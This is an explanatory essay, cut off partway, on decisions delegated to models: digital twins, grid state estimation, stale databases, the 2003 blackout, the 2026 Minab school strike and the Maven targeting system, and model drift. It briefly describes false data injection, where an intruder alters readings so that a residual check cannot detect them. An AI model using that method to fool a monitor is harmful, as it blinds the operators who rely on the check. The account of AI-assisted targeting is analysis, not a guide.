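# Failure modes when decisions are delegated to simulated models of the world

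## Acting on a model instead of on direct observation

Organisations often make decisions about a system by consulting a computer model of it instead of observing it directly. An airline can schedule engine repairs using a computer model of each engine, and a data centre operator can set the cooling using a forecast of tomorrow's temperatures. An AI agent can choose a robot's next movement by predicting where each possible movement would lead. In all these cases the decision depends on a model, so an error in the model can lead to a bad decision.

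Direct observation is evidence about the real system that does not pass through the model being checked, such as a clerk's count of boxes on a shelf or a mechanic's inspection of an opened engine. It can be wrong, since clerks miscount, but it helps check the model because its errors differ from the model's. Rereading a faulty thermometer that feeds the model helps little because the new reading has the same error as the model's input.

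### The decision loop

Decisions of this kind follow a loop with six steps.

1. Sensors, staff and databases supply data about the real system.
2. Software turns the data into a state estimate, the model's current best guess of the system's condition.
3. The model simulates what would follow from each available option.
4. A person or a program compares the simulated results and chooses an option.
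5. Someone, or some machine, carries out the choice in the real system.
6. New data show what happened, and software or engineers use them to correct the state estimate and sometimes the model itself.

Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, put this loop into symbols. Their test case was a drone whose airframe may suffer damage in flight, so that its control system has to choose between aggressive manoeuvres and gentler ones. Let $S_t$ be the true physical state of the drone at time $t$, and $o_t$ the data that arrive at that time. The digital state $D_t$ is the set of parameters that configure the computer models. $Q_t$ stands for the quantities the models predict, $u_t$ for the action, and $R_t$ for the reward, a score of how good the situation is. The calculation then has three parts:

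- $p(D_t \mid D_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, o_t)$ updates the digital state from its previous value, the last action and the new data;
- $p(Q_t \mid D_t)$ predicts the quantities of interest from the digital state;
- $p(R_t \mid D_t, Q_t, u_t, o_t)$ scores the result.

Each expression gives the probability of the item before the bar, given the items after it. The true state $S_t$ appears in none of them. The real drone affects the calculation only through the data $o_t$, so damage that does not change the data cannot affect the decision.

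Kapteyn and colleagues calibrated their models with measurements from a physical drone, but the in-flight damage in their demonstration was synthetic. They also deliberately simplify the digital state, which generally covers only enough of the physical state to support the decision and is small enough to compute. A later version of the same approach, *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025), chooses the digital state from a fixed list of configurations. Sensors reveal the physical state only partly and indirectly, so the data cannot identify one configuration with certainty. For example, two kinds of damage might produce the same readings.

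AI agents that plan ahead go through much the same loop. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on such agents, divides the loop into data, state, prediction, planning, action and feedback, and traces how errors pass from one stage to the next. In one hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. It therefore predicts a clear path, takes it, and collides with the obstacle because it has too little time to stop. The planning was sound but relied on a faulty state. If the agent then learns from a corrupted record of the collision during the feedback stage, the error persists after the event.

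### Twins, dashboards, fused pictures and world models

A digital twin is a computational model of a particular real system, such as an aircraft, a tumour, a forest or a city, that takes in data from that system and guides decisions about it. The term emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, although weather forecasters had long combined live data with numerical models. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, give a widely used definition in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). It requires a twin to mimic the structure, context and behaviour of its real counterpart, update dynamically with data from it, have a predictive capability and inform decisions.

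The committee added a sentence to make explicit that the link between the virtual and the physical must run both ways. Data from the real system change the model, and the model's output changes the real system or how people measure it. An ordinary simulation lacks this link; an engineer can simulate a bridge design, for example, without any bridge existing.

Researchers disagree about whether a digital twin must control its real counterpart automatically. The National Academies accept a return path that runs through a person, such as a doctor who reads a recommendation and changes a treatment. A common typology from Kritzinger and colleagues is stricter. As *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) summarises it, a digital model receives its data by hand, a digital shadow continuously processes data from the real system, and only a digital twin can also control that system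 automatically. The broader meaning suits the study of delegated decisions better, because a doctor who carries out the model's recommendation closes the loop just as a motor does. Readers who see the word "twin" in a company's brochure or a journal article need to check which meaning applies.

A dashboard displays selected measures, computed from records and sensors, that managers or operators act on. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a modern car's display of speed and mileage as an example of a digital shadow. Such a dashboard may only estimate the present. It does not simulate what would happen if the driver braked, so the driver predicts that from experience. Some business dashboards add a forecast, which makes them more like a digital twin.

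A fused picture combines several sources, such as sensors, databases and reports, into a single view of a situation. A coastguard might merge radar, ships' radio signals and port records into one map of vessels. Like a dashboard, the map estimates the present and need not predict anything. It can also hide disagreements that the separate sources would have shown. A digital twin usually contains some fusion, and the National Academies list fusion among the tasks on the path from the physical system to the model.

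A world model is the part of an AI agent, usually learned from data, that predicts the results of an action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a model that takes the history so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is or what it should predict, and proposes defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes. According to Wang and colleagues, a world model differs from a twin mainly in that a twin belongs to one asset and has to stay synchronised with it, while a world model may learn regularities that hold across many assets and tasks.

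| | Estimates the present | Predicts the effect of an action | Tied to one real system | How it reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Yes, as selected measures | Usually not | Yes | A person reads it |
| Fused picture | Yes, from several sources | Usually not | Yes | A person or other software uses it |
| Digital twin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommendation to a person, or command to a machine |
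| World model | Yes, often in a form people cannot read | Yes | Not necessarily | The agent compares predicted outcomes |

*From Digital Twins to World Models* (2026) makes a different distinction, describing digital twins as physics-based replicas and world models as learned and compact. That fits many current systems, but Kapteyn and colleagues allow the models inside a twin to be physical equations, neural networks or plain rules.

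### Why organisations delegate

One reason to act on a model is that direct observation can be too slow. A National Academies committee put the time available for a real-time decision at anything from fractions of a second, in automated engineering control, to minutes or hours, in clinical decision support. An inspector cannot visit a wind turbine and report back within a second. The committee also found that the most detailed trusted models will in many cases be too slow to support the decision, so designers have to substitute faster, simplified ones.

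Scale is another reason to act on a model. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software then selects from billions of possible actions, choosing those with the lowest predicted consumption that still satisfy the safety constraints. Improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later.

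Some systems are also hard to inspect directly. Nobody can walk around a spacecraft in flight, and a surgeon cannot open a patient every week to see how a tumour responds. Some trials also cost too much to run for real. The US Air Force Research Laboratory started its Airframe Digital Twin programme to balance the risk of catastrophic failure against the cost and downtime of maintenance. Flying aircraft until they broke would be an absurd way to find that balance, but engineers can try dangerous options in a simulation and discard them.

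The conditions that make a model attractive, such as too little time, too many components, a place nobody can enter or a test that costs too much, also make direct observation scarce. Organisations therefore tend to rely most on models where they have the fewest independent ways to check them.

### Advice, approval and automatic action

An organisation can delegate all or part of a decision to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), a standard reference in automation research, separate four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate any of these and leave the others to people. A dashboard, for example, gathers information and does much of the analysis, but the manager still decides. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) summarises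 their ten levels of automation, which run from no computer assistance to a computer that decides everything and acts alone.

Three degrees of delegation are enough for most purposes. With advice, the model's output informs a person who chooses and acts. With approval, the system proposes an action and carries it out once a person consents. With fully automatic action, the system acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It argues that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

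A system can have more autonomy over some decisions than others. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) defines four levels. At the third, software on the ground may act on faults without human approval but must still submit mission-wide plans for approval. At the fourth, it also executes those plans and reports the results.

Google's cooling system moved from recommending actions to taking them automatically because its operators asked for the change, telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system operates within a deliberately narrow range, a local control system checks each instruction, and operators can take back control at any time. Security concerns can lead designers to avoid automatic control. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), which concerns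 computing spread over several facilities, considers it highly unlikely that a twin could be allowed to control the system, and so models a one-way shadow.

A supervisor's approval can be a safeguard, but how much it adds depends on what the supervisor can see. A supervisor who sees only the model's display can catch a proposal that looks odd there, but has no way to notice that the display is wrong.

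### Publicity and evidence

The National Academies accept that some digital twins have delivered practical value, but report a view raised in several of their information-gathering sessions that publicity currently outweighs the evidence of success. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the Academies' committee that the evidence of "success and added value is seriously lacking". Willcox and Segundo repeat the judgement in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, but this is not independent support, because Willcox chaired the committee and Segundo directed the study.

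The committee based its judgement on briefings, but a count from one field supports it. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies from 2017 to 2024 that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin of a patient or some part of one. Only 18 met the National Academies' definition. In 17 of these, a person carried out the recommendations, and the one automatic case involved a defibrillator. Eight of the 18 studies shared just three models of metabolism, so there were fewer than 18 distinct twins. The largest group, 56 studies, described models that neither took in new data over time nor supported any decision. Only two of the 149 studies mentioned the full set of validation procedures that the National Academies recommend.

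Given the lack of published evidence, calling a product a "twin" doesn't establish much about whether anyone has compared its decisions with the real system. Digital twins may still have succeeded many times in industry, where firms have little reason to publish.

### A warehouse run by a stock model

In an invented example of this loop, a warehouse sells only cartons of printer paper. It ships an average of 40 cartons a day, the supplier delivers five days after an order, and the manager wants 60 cartons in reserve. The software therefore reorders when stock falls to 5 × 40 + 60 = 260 cartons.

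Every evening the software takes the previous evening's stock estimate, adds the deliveries that staff have scanned and subtracts the scanned sales. If the result is 260 or less and no order is on its way, it simulates the coming weeks for several order sizes. It then sends the supplier the order with the lowest expected total cost of storage, transport and lost sales. Once a month it recalculates average daily sales from the records. The only regular direct observation is a yearly count of the stock on the shelves by staff. Even this modest program would count as a digital twin under the narrow typology, because scans come in and orders go out automatically.

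Suppose that water ruins 70 cartons and nobody records the loss. On the evening when the estimate falls to 260, the shelf holds 190. Five days of sales would take 200, so the warehouse falls 10 cartons short. The reserve would have absorbed an unrecorded loss of 50. The missing 70 would also not matter on an evening with 600 cartons in stock, because the software would not order either way. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes which options are feasible, how they rank or which one the system selects.

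An order can be wrong even when the stock count is exact. If a school opens nearby and daily demand rises to 55 cartons, the store needs 275 cartons for five days, but the model keeps using the old average of 40 a day until the next monthly recalculation. If a flood closes the supplier's road and delivery takes eight days, the store needs 320 cartons but has only 260, and the model does not account for floods. If the software also chooses among thirty suppliers by predicted cost, the supplier with the lowest predicted cost will often be one whose cost the model has underestimated.

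Decisions based on the model can also distort the data used to update it. An empty shelf produces no sales, so the monthly recalculation lowers the demand estimate, the next orders shrink and the shelf empties more often. People can also trust the model over direct observation. When a clerk reports that the shelf is empty, the manager sends the clerk back to look again because the stock record still counts ruined cartons and shows 70 available.

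## When the picture of the present is wrong

The software in the paper warehouse estimates its stock by simple arithmetic, but most systems have a harder job. The operator of an electricity grid wants to know the voltage at every substation and the flow on every line, but has meters on only some of them, and the meters never agree exactly. The standard method for combining these readings into a single estimate of the grid's state also checks them for faults. The check works well for some faults but cannot detect others.

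### Computing the state from measurements

Let $x$ be the unknown state, written as a list of $n$ numbers, and $z$ the list of $m$ readings. In the simplest case

$$z = Hx + e$$

where the matrix $H$ gives the readings that perfect instruments would return for any state, and $e$ holds the errors of the real instruments. The method of least squares chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ that brings $Hx$ as close as possible to the readings. It minimises

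$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\frac{z_i - (Hx)_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of instrument $i$, so that a precise meter counts for more than a crude one. The answer is $\hat{x} = (H^\top R^{-1} H)^{-1} H^\top R^{-1} z$, with $R$ holding the squared typical errors. Schweppe and Wildes (1970), in *Power System Static-State Estimation*, brought the method to electricity grids. Flows on a grid do not depend linearly on voltages, so grid software repeats the calculation from a better starting point each time until the answer settles. Sometimes it never settles, and the operator gets no estimate.

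The residual of each reading, $r_i = z_i - (H\hat{x})_i$, is the difference between the instrument's reading and the reading the estimate predicts. When instruments err independently and by their usual amounts, $J(\hat{x})$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore set an alarm threshold that good data would exceed only, say, one time in twenty. The test needs more readings than unknowns, since otherwise the estimate can fit any readings perfectly.

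Suppose two meters measure the flow in one pipe, each with a typical error of 2 litres per second. The true flow is about 100. The meters read 100 and 121, so the estimate is their average, 110.5, and the residuals are −10.5 and +10.5. That makes $J = 2 \times (10.5/2)^2 \approx 55$, far above the one-in-twenty threshold of 3.84, and the software raises an alarm. The residuals are the same size, so they don't show which meter is at fault. A third meter reading 101 would make that clear. The average becomes 107.3, the meter reading 121 has by far the largest residual, and removing it lowers the estimate to 100.5.

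### Errors that every source shares

If a technician calibrates both meters against the same faulty reference, they might read 120 and 121 while the true flow is still about 100. The estimate is then 120.5, the residuals are only half a litre, and $J$ is 0.125. The software reports excellent data, although the estimate is about a fifth too high.

No threshold on the residuals can detect errors of the form $e = Hc$, because they look exactly like a change of $c$ in the state. The readings become $z = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)$, which fit the false state $x + c$ as well as the error-free readings would have fitted the true state $x$, so the residuals do not change. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that an intruder who knows $H$ and controls the right meters can use this to change the estimate without changing any residual.

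Redundancy can even make things worse. If engineers add an accurate meter to the two faulty ones and it reads 100, the average is 113.7 and the accurate meter is furthest from it. Software that discards the worst outlier would throw out the only correct reading. An engineer who diverts the flow into a tank and times how long it takes to fill would find the error, because this test does not depend on the faulty reference.

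### Counting one source twice

A similar mistake happens with reports instead of meters. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a building is a military site. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time reports that it is. That multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, giving 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second report from an equally reliable, independent source multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

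If both sources copied one old record, though, the second report adds no information, and the probability that the building is military is still 80 per cent. Software that treats the reports as independent will show 94 per cent. With five copies it will show 99.9 per cent, although one in five such buildings will still not be military. This is a constant risk when many sources are fused into one picture, because databases feed one another and reports rarely include a full history of where their content came from.

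Engineers who fuse sensor data have a partial remedy. Two independent estimates, each with an error variance of 4, combine to a variance of 2. *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (Julier and Uhlmann, 1997) proposed a more cautious rule, covariance intersection, that would leave the variance in this case at 4. The rule avoids false confidence however much the estimates secretly overlap, but it ignores some genuine agreement. It also does not correct an error that both estimates contain.

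### Stale entries and commands recorded as outcomes

A record can be correct when a clerk enters it and wrong years later, even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that 2 per cent of the sites in a database change their use each year. After ten years, 18 per cent of the entries that nobody has updated are wrong, and after twenty years, 33 per cent are. A map that draws every entry with the same symbol hides this. The date of the last check is part of the evidence for an entry, and software that omits it makes an old entry look recently checked.

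Other records show what someone ordered instead of what happened. A well-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should, and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. They took more than two hours to block the leak, and much of the reactor core melted.

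*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes evidence that should have shown the operators that a valve they believed closed was open. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which the plant's procedures listed as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted this because a smaller leak had been heating the pipe for some time. Gauges on the tank that caught the escaping water were out of sight on a panel behind the main controls. The operators also had no instrument for the water level in the reactor. They inferred it from the level in a neighbouring vessel, which was rising as the reactor lost water, and so they cut back the emergency cooling. US regulators later required plants to indicate directly whether such valves are open.

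### Phantom stock

Some errors in the state estimate also block the data that would correct them. One example is phantom stock, the retail term for goods that exist only in the computer. Suppose a shop reorders an item when its recorded stock falls to one, and a thief takes two. Once customers have bought the rest, the shelf is empty but the record still shows two. No further sales can lower the record, so the software never reorders. An item gets stuck this way whenever the unrecorded loss exceeds the reorder level. The paper warehouse reorders at 260 cartons, so its 70 ruined cartons cause a shortage but not a permanent one. Slow-selling items with low reorder levels are the ones at risk.

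The data look consistent throughout, because the software would also record zero sales if customers had lost interest. A shop can watch for unusually long gaps between sales, which works for popular items. An item that normally sells two a day has about a two-in-a-billion chance of going ten days without a sale. For an item that sells once a week, the chance is 24 per cent, so alerts would mostly send staff to check full shelves.

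Wrong inventory records are common. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records with the shelves in 37 stores of one large retailer and found that 65 per cent did not match. Some records overstated the stock and others understated it, but only an overstatement can stop the system from reordering an item that has run out. Kang and Gershwin (2005), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, found in simulations that even a small rate of undetected loss can empty shelves so often that the lost sales far exceed the value of the missing goods. Reordering resumes once a person counts the shelf and corrects the record.

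### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored the wider region. By early afternoon both had lost track of the grid's current state, in different ways.

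MISO's trouble began at 12:15, when a residual check correctly flagged a mismatch too large to accept in its state estimator's solution. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the estimator, which still modeled the line as in service. In the notation above, $H$ no longer matched the grid. An analyst corrected the status by hand and got a good solution around 13:00. To do so he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

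Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running automatically. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had failed, and the readings again did not match the estimator's map of the grid. An engineer suspected that the line was out, but a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. He spent another twenty minutes trying to make the numbers fit before someone telephoned the neighbouring grid operator to check. The estimator was running automatically again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

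FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and alarms stopped. Because the program reported only problems, the lack of alarms looked the same as normal operation. The servers hosting the program then failed, and the company's computer staff restarted one of them at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the control room whether any were coming through.

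Meanwhile, the neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 to ask about a shared line that had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the event. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the high-voltage lines feeding the Cleveland and Akron area sagged into trees and failed without setting off an alarm. At 15:36, MISO called to warn about the consequences of losing one of them, Hanna–Juniper, which had failed four minutes earlier. Operators at a nuclear plant also called about voltage swings. A FirstEnergy operator first told the computer staff at about 15:42 that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating.

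The callers were reporting what their own instruments showed, so their calls were the closest thing the control room had to direct observation. The operators gave more weight to their own screens, which showed no alarms, an example of what psychologists call automation bias. This delayed their response. The task force concluded that by around 15:46 the only way left to avert the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and nobody did so. Another line failed at 16:05, and the cascade followed.

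### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. Parents were already on their way to collect their children because news of the bombing had reached the school.

Outsiders have independently established part of the story. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images that the newspaper examined with outside experts. The school building once belonged to an adjoining naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force. A wall separated them by 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the newspaper judged that it appeared to show a Tomahawk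 cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Iranian state television also circulated photographs of missile fragments, but CNN could not confirm where they were found, according to its report *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published by KSL.

Estimates of the number of dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, puts it between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). This gives its count the firmest basis. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and the Post, citing Iranian state media, at least 175. The highest count, also from state media, is 182, made up of 168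 children and 14 adults. Some reports give 168 as the total and others as the number of children, which may account for part of the spread.

Nearly all public information about the internal targeting process comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts fit together fairly well in the following order.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database listed the Minab building as part of the naval site, which it once was. The database holds thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an office responsible for keeping it current. Its core, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. An automated replacement is years late. Military officers built the coordinates for the strike from the outdated data, according to a New York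 Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). The Post's sources gave less consistent accounts. One recalled the building as an approved target listed as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press much the same account and added that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

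A separate list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, should have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office for preventing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date. Cuts to the office under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the updating.

Three sources told CNN that commanders ignored alerts in the target software that prompted users to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. This is the most serious allegation in the case, because it would mean that the system had flagged its data as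 uncertain and people overrode the warning. It rests on anonymous sources speaking to one news organisation.

Military doctrine also offers a formal check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but commanders may skip it. Outsiders don't know whether they did so here. The pace left little time for vetting. By 11 March, twelve days into the war, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, more than 450 a day. If an analyst takes an hour to compare one old entry with new images, checking a day's targets would take nearly 60 analysts working full eight-hour shifts. The hour is a guess, but the number of analysts needed grows in proportion to the number of targets, and the Post's sources thought the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for the database.

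If these accounts are right, the strike is a case of double counting as well as stale data. A reviewer who consults the same record as the last one adds no evidence, so an entry that passes repeated reviews can seem better supported than it is. The independent evidence was in the 2019 note, the satellite images and Iranian business listings. Albergotti (2026) mentions in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in those listings.

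The Pentagon appears not to have released its official findings as of early December. A preliminary inquiry in March found the United States at fault, according to press reports citing unnamed officials, and the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. The investigator submitted a report in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. By early July the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, but a US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) and *Hegseth Buries the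 Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026, citing Bloomberg) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest. President Trump said in June that he did not think the strike was American, but conceded in July that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible.

### What part AI played

US forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into what the military calls a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also propose which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside the system. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly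 create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. But The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

One view is that AI had little to do with the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that it looked like a common human mistake in war. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the analysts who compile target lists over decades were to blame, and that software comparing old and new images would probably have spotted the new walls. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades and that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

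Critics say overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths, according to the Arms Control Association. The pace of targeting supports this view. People familiar with the system told the Post that Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates, ranked targets by importance, and turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Three people who know the vetting process said older targets may not have been rechecked at that speed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the newspaper that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge. He told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for failing to verify the data.

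The evidence for a human origin is stronger, since the false entry was years older than the campaign, but AI may still have contributed. A system that draws on the target database faster uses more of its stale entries per day, and more of them get through if checking does not speed up to match. No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or only displayed it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to strike. A person may well have approved this target, perhaps based on the same old entry.

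### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether a system like Maven makes such errors more or less common. Airwars has attempted a comparison for Somalia, where, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on 18 November, presents the analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

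| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger campaign therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine incidents, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

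The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions from the Obama years (The Intercept, 2019). Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Amnesty International investigated and blamed looser rules of engagement for mistakes and misidentification, but the US military's Africa Command rejected all its findings (The Intercept, 2019). The new rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so they cover part of the "before" period, and the comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

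The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role from a large sample, and claims only that the data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that claim, and they would fit equally well if the AI had made no difference.

Shabibi describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer, again drawing on Manson's reporting. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The state estimate may have been accurate, since there was a vehicle on the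 road, but it did not show who was inside.

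## When the system changes and the model does not

A model can be wrong about how a system behaves even when the state estimate is exact. The paper warehouse's model was wrong in this way after a new school raised daily demand from 40 cartons to 55. Model drift is a growing mismatch between a model and its system, caused by changes in the system or in the data from it.

### Kinds of drift

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift for any model that predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $X$. Let $P_t(X, y)$ be the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome at time $t$. Drift occurs when

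$$P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y)$$

Since $P(X, y) = P(X)\,P(y \mid X)$, either factor or both can change. A change counts as drift only if it is unforeseen. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that hotter summers and cooler winters are not drift, because a model can include the seasons.

To tell the kinds apart, suppose the warehouse software predicts that each customer will order one carton a day for every 50 staff, and all the customers so far are small offices.

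In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes and the relation $P(y \mid X)$ stays the same. The warehouse wins a customer with 2,000 staff, and the rule predicts 40 cartons a day. The customer takes only 25, because large companies have always bought less paper per head. The relation between size and paper has not changed, but the rule was accurate only for small offices. A rule that was accurate for companies of every size would have predicted the new customer's demand correctly.

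In concept drift, $P(y \mid X)$ changes. Offices start sending their invoices by email and use half as much paper. The customer list looks the same as before, so nothing in the inputs hints that the predictions are now twice too high. (Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in $P(X, y)$, but the narrower meaning is common and more useful, because the remedies differ.)

The way people or instruments record the data can also change. Amos Storkey, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, calls this domain shift. The model receives only a record $x = f(x_0)$ of the underlying quantity $x_0$, and $f$ changes. If the sales office starts entering full-time equivalents instead of headcount, an office of 50 people, many of them part-time, may appear as 35. The software then predicts that the office will buy less paper, though it buys as much as before. A change in $f$ can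 alter both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$, so in the data it can look like covariate shift or concept drift.

*From prediction to practice* describes a likely example, a hospital model that predicts which patients will miss a magnetic resonance scan. Its most informative input was whether the reason for the appointment was recorded as "None Given". That label covered 13 to 15 per cent of appointments between 2015 and 2019 but 5 to 6 per cent by the time the hospital used the model, probably because staff filled in the field more often. In a 13-month trial on live appointments, the model's AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who missed a scan a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who attended, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The drop was small, and the model was weak from the start. The mix of scans had also changed, so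 the change in how often the label was used explains only part of the drop.

The kind of drift depends on the model's inputs. The new school is covariate shift if the software has a customer list, but it looks like concept drift if the software has only average sales, because demand has changed and no input explains it.

### How long an alarm takes

The obvious way to detect drift is to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a chain of paper warehouses makes 25 spot checks a week, each comparing one warehouse's forecast for one day with the number of cartons it sold. The errors have a standard deviation of 10 cartons. Demand is rising slowly, so the forecasts' daily shortfall grows by 0.5 cartons each week. An alarm sounds when the week's mean error exceeds three standard errors.

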